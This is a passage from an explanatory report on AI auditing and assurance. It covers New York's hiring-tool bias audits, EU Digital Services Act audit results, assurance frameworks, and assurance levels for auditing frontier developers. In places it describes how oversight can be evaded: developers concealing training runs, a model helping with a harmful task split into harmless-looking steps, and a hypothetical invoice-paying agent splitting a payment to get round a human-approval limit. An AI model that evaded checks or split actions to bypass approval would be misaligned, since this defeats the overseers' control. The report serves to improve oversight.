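The required calculation doesn't cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample, and a tool with a perfect ratio can still reject the best-qualified people in one group more often than in another. A low ratio can also have causes other than a faulty tool. One comment in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that relying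 solely on impact ratios equates bias with any difference in scores between groups.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, so the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports their number. The rules set no limit on that number, so an audit based on 900 applicants can comply even if it leaves out another 9,000. The auditor may also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the summary must then justify the exclusion and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

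The auditor must generally use historical data, which records how the tool treated real applicants. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives small employers a large enough sample, but a large employer's good results can hide a small one's bad results.

Auditors may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rules don't define how much is too little. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained it. This explanation matters because test data can miss bias that affects real applicants. For example, an auditor could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. A tool that ignores names would get a perfect ratio, even if it marks down career breaks and so rejects more women in practice.

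*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of evidence in AI auditing, uses the law as its case study and finds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude particular periods of historical data, as long as the choice is public. So two auditors might apply the same calculation to different data.

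### New York: who published an audit, and what the city found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers with no published audit had broken the law, a condition they called null compliance.

The reason is that New York's rules cover a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a score equally with an interview doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it concluded that it was exempt. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has no tool, has an exempt one, or is ignoring the law.

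Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using them or decided that the law didn't cover them. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample of New York's hiring tools. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also collected published audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's problems. They work for a firm that has developed a tool for complying with the law.

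The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are potential violations because a missing audit breaks the law only if the employer uses a covered tool.

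According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the review also found that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete documentation and did little to look for violations itself. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it.

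The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm says algorithmic decisions are one of the department's priorities and advises employers to list the hiring tools they use. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. If the department detected the violations, a year of use could cost an employer about half a million dollars.

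### The EU: a yearly audit of broad duties

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also handle users' complaints, explain how their recommendation algorithms work, and keep a public archive of adverts. Each company must pay an independent auditor to assess its compliance once a year.

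Few of these audits cover AI chatbots, but that is changing. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties this designation brings, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for performing the audits. For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments (the company complied, but the auditor suggests improvements) or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it.

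The regulation is less clear about who decides what the duties mean. The company must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses, and the auditor must define the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that this lets an auditor use the company's units of measurement but not its interpretation of the law. Otherwise, the auditor would be assessing compliance with the company's own reading of the DSA.

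Most auditors in the first round did roughly that. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, used the text of the law as its criteria and added management's definitions where these existed. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as 72 hours. It took "frequently" posting clearly illegal content to mean seven infringements in a year, after which it would suspend the user for 24 hours. An auditor can check precisely whether Facebook kept to those numbers, but nobody in that audit assessed whether the threshold of seven was too high.

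The DSA also requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice of this feed. EY's report didn't mention the problem, and Holznagel suggests this was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

The same rules allowed a more demanding approach. When FTI Consulting audited X, it ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to decide whether the language was "clear" and "plain", and disclosed the benchmark it used.

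### The EU: the results of each round

The accounting firm KPMG has compared the published reports twice, in *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits some of the platforms. The first-round counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| | Published late 2024 | Published late 2025 |
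|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Counts of negative reports in the first round vary. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18, apparently because it includes reports with no overall opinion. The overall opinion conveys very little, because a company that fails one duty gets the same result as one that fails twenty.

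The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. In the 2025 reports, auditors most often found fault with how platforms met the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to appeal, with 43% of conclusions negative. Only 5% of conclusions were negative on the duty to assess systemic risks and 9% on the duty to reduce them, though nearly half the conclusions on each came with comments.

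An auditor can count the missing notices in a sample of reported posts but has no comparable way to count what a risk assessment overlooked. The audits therefore don't show that platforms are better at managing risks to society than at sending notices. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 of the first reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether the company had documented its risks and linked each one to a countermeasure. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one.

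Auditors were also cautious about the algorithms. In its first report on YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. In the 2025 reports, no platform received a negative conclusion on the transparency of its recommendation system, whereas up to a quarter had on some points the year before. Platforms may well have improved their explanations, but better disclosure is not evidence that the algorithms are safe.

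KPMG attributes the negative conclusions of 2024 mainly to weak internal controls, poor documentation, new processes that were not yet working properly, and samples in which staff had missed deadlines or ignored procedures. It also found that some platforms, which were allowed to write their own criteria, had set benchmarks too ambiguous for an auditor to test.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December 2026, when some companies had still not published theirs. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines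 the Commission issued in July 2025, so auditors finally have a benchmark for these measures that the platforms didn't write.

### The EU: points on which auditors would not conclude

For 9 of the 19 platforms in the first round, the auditor reached no conclusion on several duties. EY left 14 provisions for Facebook without a conclusion, and KPMG left six for TikTok. In the second round, 18% of the reports that covered the duty to assess systemic risks reached no conclusion on it.

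KPMG's comparison excludes these points from its shares of positive and negative conclusions, so the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% shows improvement only among the duties that auditors were willing to judge.

Missing evidence explains some of the gaps. KPMG gives it as the main reason at the clothing retailer Zalando in 2025, and some marketplaces had incomplete records of whether they had warned buyers of illegal products. In 2024 auditors could not test one duty because the Commission had not yet published its list of dispute-settlement bodies. Zalando's auditor gave no conclusion on it, while others declared it out of scope or gave a positive conclusion, reasoning that the platform had prepared as far as it could. The results for this duty therefore differed because auditors handled the missing list differently.

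Most of the gaps in the audits of social media platforms, however, arose because the Commission was already investigating the platform. The European Contact Group, which represents large accounting firms, advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no provision in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty under investigation, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

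FTI did not follow the advice when it audited X. It gave negative conclusions on X's risk assessment and risk reduction while the Commission was investigating both. Among other gaps, X could not produce a separate assessment it said it had made of the risks of its data practices. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and cited the investigation as a reason. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, and its other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments.

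Commission investigations can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and EY cited the investigations when it withheld conclusions on Facebook's risk duties that year. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), that risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. An auditor could have used Meta's own records to examine how it treated scam adverts in 2024. The conclusion might have been wrong, but users and officials would have had an assessment to use two years earlier.

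### Which failures came from the rules, and which from enforcement

The Commission publishes a list of the companies that must have a DSA audit, so anyone can see who is late. KPMG could therefore name Temu and XNXX as having published nothing by December 2025. New York has no such list because each employer decides privately whether the law applies to it. This is a flaw in how the law is written, and the city could fix it by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of whether the law covers it and why. More inspectors would help less, since they would still have to find out which employers use which software.

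The Comptroller made 17 findings and the department made one, though both applied the same law to the same companies. The gap is an enforcement failure, because the department did not look as hard as the Comptroller.

Even if better enforcement made every employer comply, New York's audits wouldn't show whether hiring tools choose capable people or treat disabled applicants fairly. But their narrow scope makes them easier to check. A reader with the underlying counts can recalculate an impact ratio in a minute, whereas checking an auditor's view that a platform's safeguards are "proportionate" would mean repeating much of the audit.

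In the EU, it is harder to say who is to blame for the weak criteria. The rules are partly responsible, because the regulation invites auditors to start from the company's benchmarks, as Illinois does with developers' safety frameworks. But FTI's work shows that the rules also allowed auditors to ask for more. The Commission could have told them to, as it later did for one subject in its guidelines on protecting minors.

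The missing conclusions are mainly an enforcement problem. Albert found that, as of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation, and the accounting firms were still withholding them. X's change of auditor exposed a weakness in the DSA itself, which lets a company replace a critical auditor, without the Commission's approval, with one whose professional body advises silence on the disputed points.

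## Choosing an assurance framework and a level of assurance

New York's auditors had to do a set calculation, and the EU's had to judge compliance with a list of duties. An auditor with more discretion usually starts from an assurance framework, a published set of rules on what to examine, how to judge it and how to report the result. The main frameworks examine different things, such as how a company manages its AI, whether a particular safeguard worked, or how a model scores in tests. Each supports a different kind of conclusion, so the client should first decide which kind it needs.

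### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation decides which activities the system will cover, assesses the risks and the likely effects on people, and picks its safeguards. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

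A certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and inspects a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers, including how competent their auditors must be. The standard does not cover assurance of individual AI systems, and nobody has yet aligned it with the accountants' standards, as Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* points out.

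The certifier may write, "Within the stated scope, this organisation's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." The scope deserves a careful look because a company can have one department certified and leave out the one that builds the models.

The main objection to auditing only the management system, made in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), is that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. The audit will not catch the bias because the certifier examines the management system, not the model's outputs. Brown's firm sells audits that might catch it, but the objection doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

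There are still good reasons to choose certification. A sound routine for approving models also applies to models the company hasn't built yet. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, because companies seldom change who may approve or stop a release. It rates audits of a model's behaviour as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. These ratings seem right, though they are judgements rather than measurements.

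### Attesting to a claim or a control

ISAE 3000, the accountants' general standard, can be used for any claim that meets its preconditions. In an attestation engagement, the company measures something and publishes the result, and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, which in AI often takes skills that an accounting firm has to hire. Either way, the auditor gathers evidence from records, samples, interviews and observation, and gives an opinion on that one claim. Because the standard covers such a wide range of claims, it is the natural choice when a client has an unusual question. But it contains no criteria for AI, so somebody has to write them.

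SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), does come with criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes them as the framework that licensed independent accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. The AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026), so anyone commissioning a report next year should specify which version applies.

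A control is a routine or mechanism that should prevent or catch an error. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every change to its AI agent's permissions. An auditor can examine two things about this control:

- **Its design.** Would the rule stop a bad change if everyone followed it? It wouldn't if one engineer could approve a change twice from two accounts.
- **Its operation.** Did two engineers approve every change from January to June? The auditor takes the list of changes from the software, picks perhaps 40, and looks for both approvals.

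A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months. After a Type 1 examination, the auditor may write that the controls "were suitably designed" on 30 June, and after a Type 2, that they also "operated effectively" from January to June. A Type 1 report is useful for a new system with no history. A buyer offered only a Type 1 report for a system that has run for two years should ask why there is no Type 2.

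The White House accord's claim that safety controls are working concerns their operation. If a developer hires an auditor on 31 December, the auditor could report on the controls' design within weeks, but would need months of records before reporting on their operation.

SOC 2 has no criteria for whether an AI system gives good answers or takes safe actions. In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to fill some of this gap. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to Desai, the certification combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests are far more frequent than a yearly audit, but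 a company may still give an agent several new tools between tests.

### Testing a model against principles

Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness, transparency and human oversight. For each principle, the company answers questions about its processes and is asked for documents to support its answers. For fairness, robustness and explainability, the company also runs software tests on the model.

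One fairness question on the questionnaire, for example, is whether the company has a documented process for choosing a fairness measure that suits the model's purpose. The software then calculates fairness measures for different groups in a set of test data. The original toolkit suits conventional models that sort or score, such as those for credit decisions. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which maintains it, offers a separate toolkit for language models.

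The company usually runs AI Verify itself, so the result is a self-assessment unless an outsider repeats the tests or checks how the company ran them. AI Verify sets no pass mark. An outsider who ran it could write, "On this dataset, the model's error rate was 4% for group A and 7% for group B," and leave readers to decide whether the difference is acceptable. These figures are more useful than a certificate in that they describe the model, and another tester with the same data can reproduce them. They don't measure how the model performs for people unlike those in the dataset.

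### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. The author states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each.

Suppose a company claims that its invoice-paying agent cannot pay out more than £1,000 without a person's approval. It might divide the claim into three parts:

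1. The bank rejects any payment above £1,000 that lacks a one-time code.
2. Only the finance manager's phone receives the code.
3. The agent cannot read messages on that phone.

The bank's settings, the phone records and an attempted break-in could provide evidence for the three smaller claims. All three might be true and the main claim still false, because the agent could split a £5,000 invoice into ten payments of £500. A list of controls wouldn't necessarily reveal this gap, but a reviewer of a safety case has to look for it, because the job is to check whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one.

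The company writes the safety case, and the auditor reviews it against the level of risk that the company or its regulator accepts and the ordinary rules of sound argument. The auditor may conclude: "The evidence supports the claim that the system is acceptably safe for this use, as long as the following assumptions hold."

Safety cases suit new systems for which nobody has written a standard. Much of the case for trusting frontier models has been that they are unable to do serious harm, as shown by their failure at harmful tasks in tests. Gomez and colleagues observe that recent models have crossed developers' thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The argument that those models are safe has to rest on safeguards, which sometimes fail.

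Long arguments are also less reliable than they look. If a case depends on five independent steps, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Authors can also be too confident in the conclusion before they start. The official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people, found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

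### Frameworks for improving a system

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed their framework for outside assessors who want to examine how a company built a system and what the system does. The assessor first fills in a table of who was responsible for what at each stage, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews managers, developers, users and the communities the system affects, using set questions. Finally, the assessor rates the process and the results against a table of best practices and writes a report with recommendations.

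The researchers tried the framework on a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in both settings and turns up problems specific to each system. But they ran the trials themselves and did not compare the framework with another method, so the trials can't show whether it finds more than an experienced auditor would without it.

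An assessor using this framework could report where the system follows best practice, where it falls short, and what changes they recommend. This is more helpful to a company than a pass or a fail, but less helpful to an outsider who wants to know whether a particular claim is true. An assessor who returns the next year to judge the changes they recommended would also have a self-review problem.

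The better-known AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out the context and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). Each function lists desirable outcomes, but organisations decide how far to pursue them. NIST issues no certificate, and Kim and colleagues class the framework, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as guidance that organisations mainly use internally. An auditor can draw good questions from the framework, but can check a company's claim to comply with it only once the company specifies which outcomes it means and what would count as achieving them.

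The UK has tried to develop the market for outside assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but found that independent assurers made up a fairly small part of that market. According to Brown, the roadmap included an £11 million innovation fund and a group to lay the foundations for a code of ethics and a skills framework. The roadmap contains no criteria for an auditor to audit against, and the government that published it has since left office.

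### One credit model, four conclusions

Compact illustrates AI assurance with a fictional lender, SmartLoan, whose model scores each loan applicant and then approves the loan, rejects it or refers the case to staff. Suppose a similar lender has a fairness policy. Before releasing a new version of the model, staff must check that women's approval rate is at least 0.9 times men's, and the head of risk must sign the result.

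The lender released 12 versions in 2026. Staff tested each one on the same file of applicants from 2023, and all 12 passed. The latest version approved 50% of the men in the file and 48% of the women, a ratio of 0.96. Among people who applied in 2026, it approved 50% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.80. The model gives lower scores to part-time workers, and the 2023 file contains very few of them.

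| Framework | What the auditor examines | Conclusion | Does the auditor find the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Policies, risk assessments, roles, sample records | "The lender's AI management system conforms to the standard" | Probably not |
| ISAE 3000 attestation on the control | The 12 test results and signatures | "The head of risk signed a passing test before every release" | Only if the claim also covers the control's design |
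| AI Verify | The model's results on a dataset, and a questionnaire | "On the 2023 file, the ratio was 0.96" | Only with recent applicants in the dataset |
| Safety case review | The argument that the model meets the fairness threshold for today's applicants | "The evidence does not support the claim, because the lender has not shown that its test applicants resemble current ones" | Finds the weak step, though not the 0.80 |

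The first three conclusions are all true, and a lender could print them on its website. A SOC 2 report could be just as favourable, because it might cover only how well the lender protects applicants' data.

The ISAE 3000 auditor could have found the 0.80 ratio under the same framework if the lender had made a different claim, such as "In 2026, women's approval rate was at least 0.9 times men's." The auditor would then have calculated the ratio from the lender's decision records and reported that the claim was wrong. A ratio of 0.80 doesn't prove discrimination, but an applicant or a regulator would want to know about it, and it is below the lender's own threshold.

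A poor choice of framework often shows when somebody paraphrases the conclusion. If a company rewords "our management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" as "our AI is certified safe" on its sales page, it is using a process certificate as evidence about outcomes. Other signs are a customer relying on a Type 1 report for a whole year and a company claiming to have "passed" AI Verify. A buyer can test for this by writing down the decision that depends on the report, then asking whether the auditor's exact sentence could be true even if the decision turned out badly, as it could with the lender's certificate.

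Combining frameworks helps if each covers something the others miss. The lender would benefit from pairing a yearly audit of its management system with a monthly check of actual approval rates, which would add much more than a second process certificate.

### Four levels for auditing a frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for audits of frontier developers. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more.

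| Level and duration | Access | Main methods | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited": weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
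| AAL-2, "moderate": months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; sample logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; favourable test results picked out from worse ones; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
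| AAL-3, "high": several years | Every model in full; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as managers make them; accounting for computing use | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, "very high": continuous | Tamper-evident logs; facilities, at short notice | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

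The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 is based partly on ideas from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. It might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The proposal also gives rough cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year.

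In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both only if significant investment began soon. The date for AAL-2 has passed, and only part of the work is done. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives them some of the access AAL-2 requires. But in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

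The Illinois audit seems to need AAL-2, because its auditor must report whether a developer substantially complied with its own safety framework. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and so can't tell whether staff follow the documents. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Act.

The AALs raise the scope of an audit and the strength of its conclusion together. Accountants keep the two separate, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance on a very small claim. An auditor who spent six months establishing one fact about one model beyond serious doubt would have no obvious place on the AAL scale. The names are also confusing, because "limited assurance" at AAL-1 is not the accountants' limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other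 professions' standards. A report that uses an AAL should therefore also state its exact claim and what the auditor did to check it.

### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues widen the scope at higher levels because they worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines part of a company correctly but treats the result as a conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

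- **The auditor examines the best-behaved system.** A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and also run an internal version with more permissions and fewer filters.
- **The settings change.** The model stays the same, but the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit.
- **Safe parts form an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help to carry it out when software divides the task into harmless-looking steps.
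- **The public side is secure and the private side is not.** A company may protect its product carefully and its stored model weights poorly.

Engineers in other industries know the third problem well. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The manufacturer had updated the aircraft's control software without adequately reviewing how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Aviation has dedicated audits for how parts work together. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They found 58 documents on audits of how an AI system's parts work together, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one.

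Frontier developers already hold ISO and SOC 2 certifications for security and commission outside tests of particular models. But in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of assurance over how any developer governs itself as a whole or complies with its safety framework. A reader who sees a security certificate and a good test result could conclude that the company is safe, even if nobody has examined who can overrule the safety team.

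Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should take the whole company as their main unit of analysis. That is convincing for catastrophic risks, since a single neglected system could cause the harm. It works poorly for a lender's customers, who need an auditor to examine one model closely. Even at a frontier developer, a fixed budget spread over every department pays for fewer tests of each model. Narrow audits will continue, and the easiest safeguard is for auditors to name the systems they did not examine and the settings on which their conclusion depends. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a conclusion lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true.

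### Who should accredit auditors, and who should pay them

Anyone may call themselves an AI auditor. National accreditation bodies check the firms that issue ISO certificates, and US states license the accountants who sign SOC 2 reports. No comparable body checks or licenses the people who audit a frontier developer's safety.

Brown would keep most of the accounting profession's rules as they are. Accountants spent decades working out what independence means and how a firm should control the quality of its work, and Brown argues that AI specialists are wasting time reinventing these rules when they should be writing criteria. Desai would also draw on the profession's established standards, and wants outsiders to review the quality of assessors' work. Both concede that a background in assurance isn't enough to qualify someone to judge a model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who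 has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. Few accounting firms could assemble such a team today.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a new non-profit overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

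The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and decide which of them audits which developer. Companies that opted in would pay fees into the scheme to fund the auditors. The memo acknowledges that a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could come under political pressure, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Because the scheme is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad report could also decline to join.

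Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still soften a finding to keep next year's contract. X, for example, replaced an auditor that had criticized it after just one round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. In other fields, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other kinds of client. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay, and they called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

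Poorly designed oversight could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if lenient assessors issued certificates that then helped developers in court, as California's SB 813 would allow.

The developer's power to choose its auditor looks like a more serious problem than the fact that it pays the auditor. If an outside body appointed the auditor for a fixed term of several years, and the developer could not end the contract early, the developer could pay the whole bill without gaining much influence. The outside body would still need enough qualified auditors to choose from, and there may be only a handful for frontier models.

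## Turning a principle into a claim that can be checked

Laws and company policies often supply only a principle, such as human oversight. Whichever framework the client chooses, somebody has to turn that principle into a claim that an auditor can check.

The current text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about whether a system meets almost any of these requirements.

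One paragraph of the same article is much easier to check. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law may exempt the police and border control. An auditor can list the identifications that led to action and check that two names are recorded for each, though someone still has to define "competent".

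ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that a law is too vague to serve as audit criteria if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under it. Suppose a manager at one firm approves each email before an AI agent sends it, while a manager at another skims a list of sent emails on Fridays. Both firms could report that a person oversees the agent. When a law is this vague, ICAEW expects management to write down how it has applied the law to its own business, and why. The auditor then judges the company against both the law and that document.

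### Four things to settle before reading any records

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies:

1. the policy, in a named version;
2. the actions and the period it covers;
3. the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the decision rule, meaning what the records must show for each verdict.

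"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these four points. An auditor needs to know who writes the records and who could have altered or omitted an entry, because an agent often records its own approvals. The company and the auditor should settle all four points before anyone reads the records. Otherwise, a company that finds three unapproved emails can decide that they didn't count as external.

A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts:

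- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers, and that each one complied.
- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one of those actions broke the policy. If the breach is a missing approval, the record of approvals must be complete for the relevant period, since otherwise the approval may have existed and been lost.
- Undecidable: the available evidence fits both the claim's truth and its falsehood. The auditor then names the record that would have settled it.

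One bad email is enough to contradict the claim, even if many other records are missing. Support requires evidence about every email.

Zhao adapted this method from the accountants' standard ISAE 3000 but left out materiality and sampling, so a single unapproved email among 40,000 contradicts a claim about "every" email. A company that wants to allow some exceptions can write that into the claim, for instance "at least 99.9% of emails", so that readers can see it.

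### Rewriting "a person approves every external email"

Zhao applies the method to an invented firm whose agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The firm has to make four decisions before anyone can check that claim.

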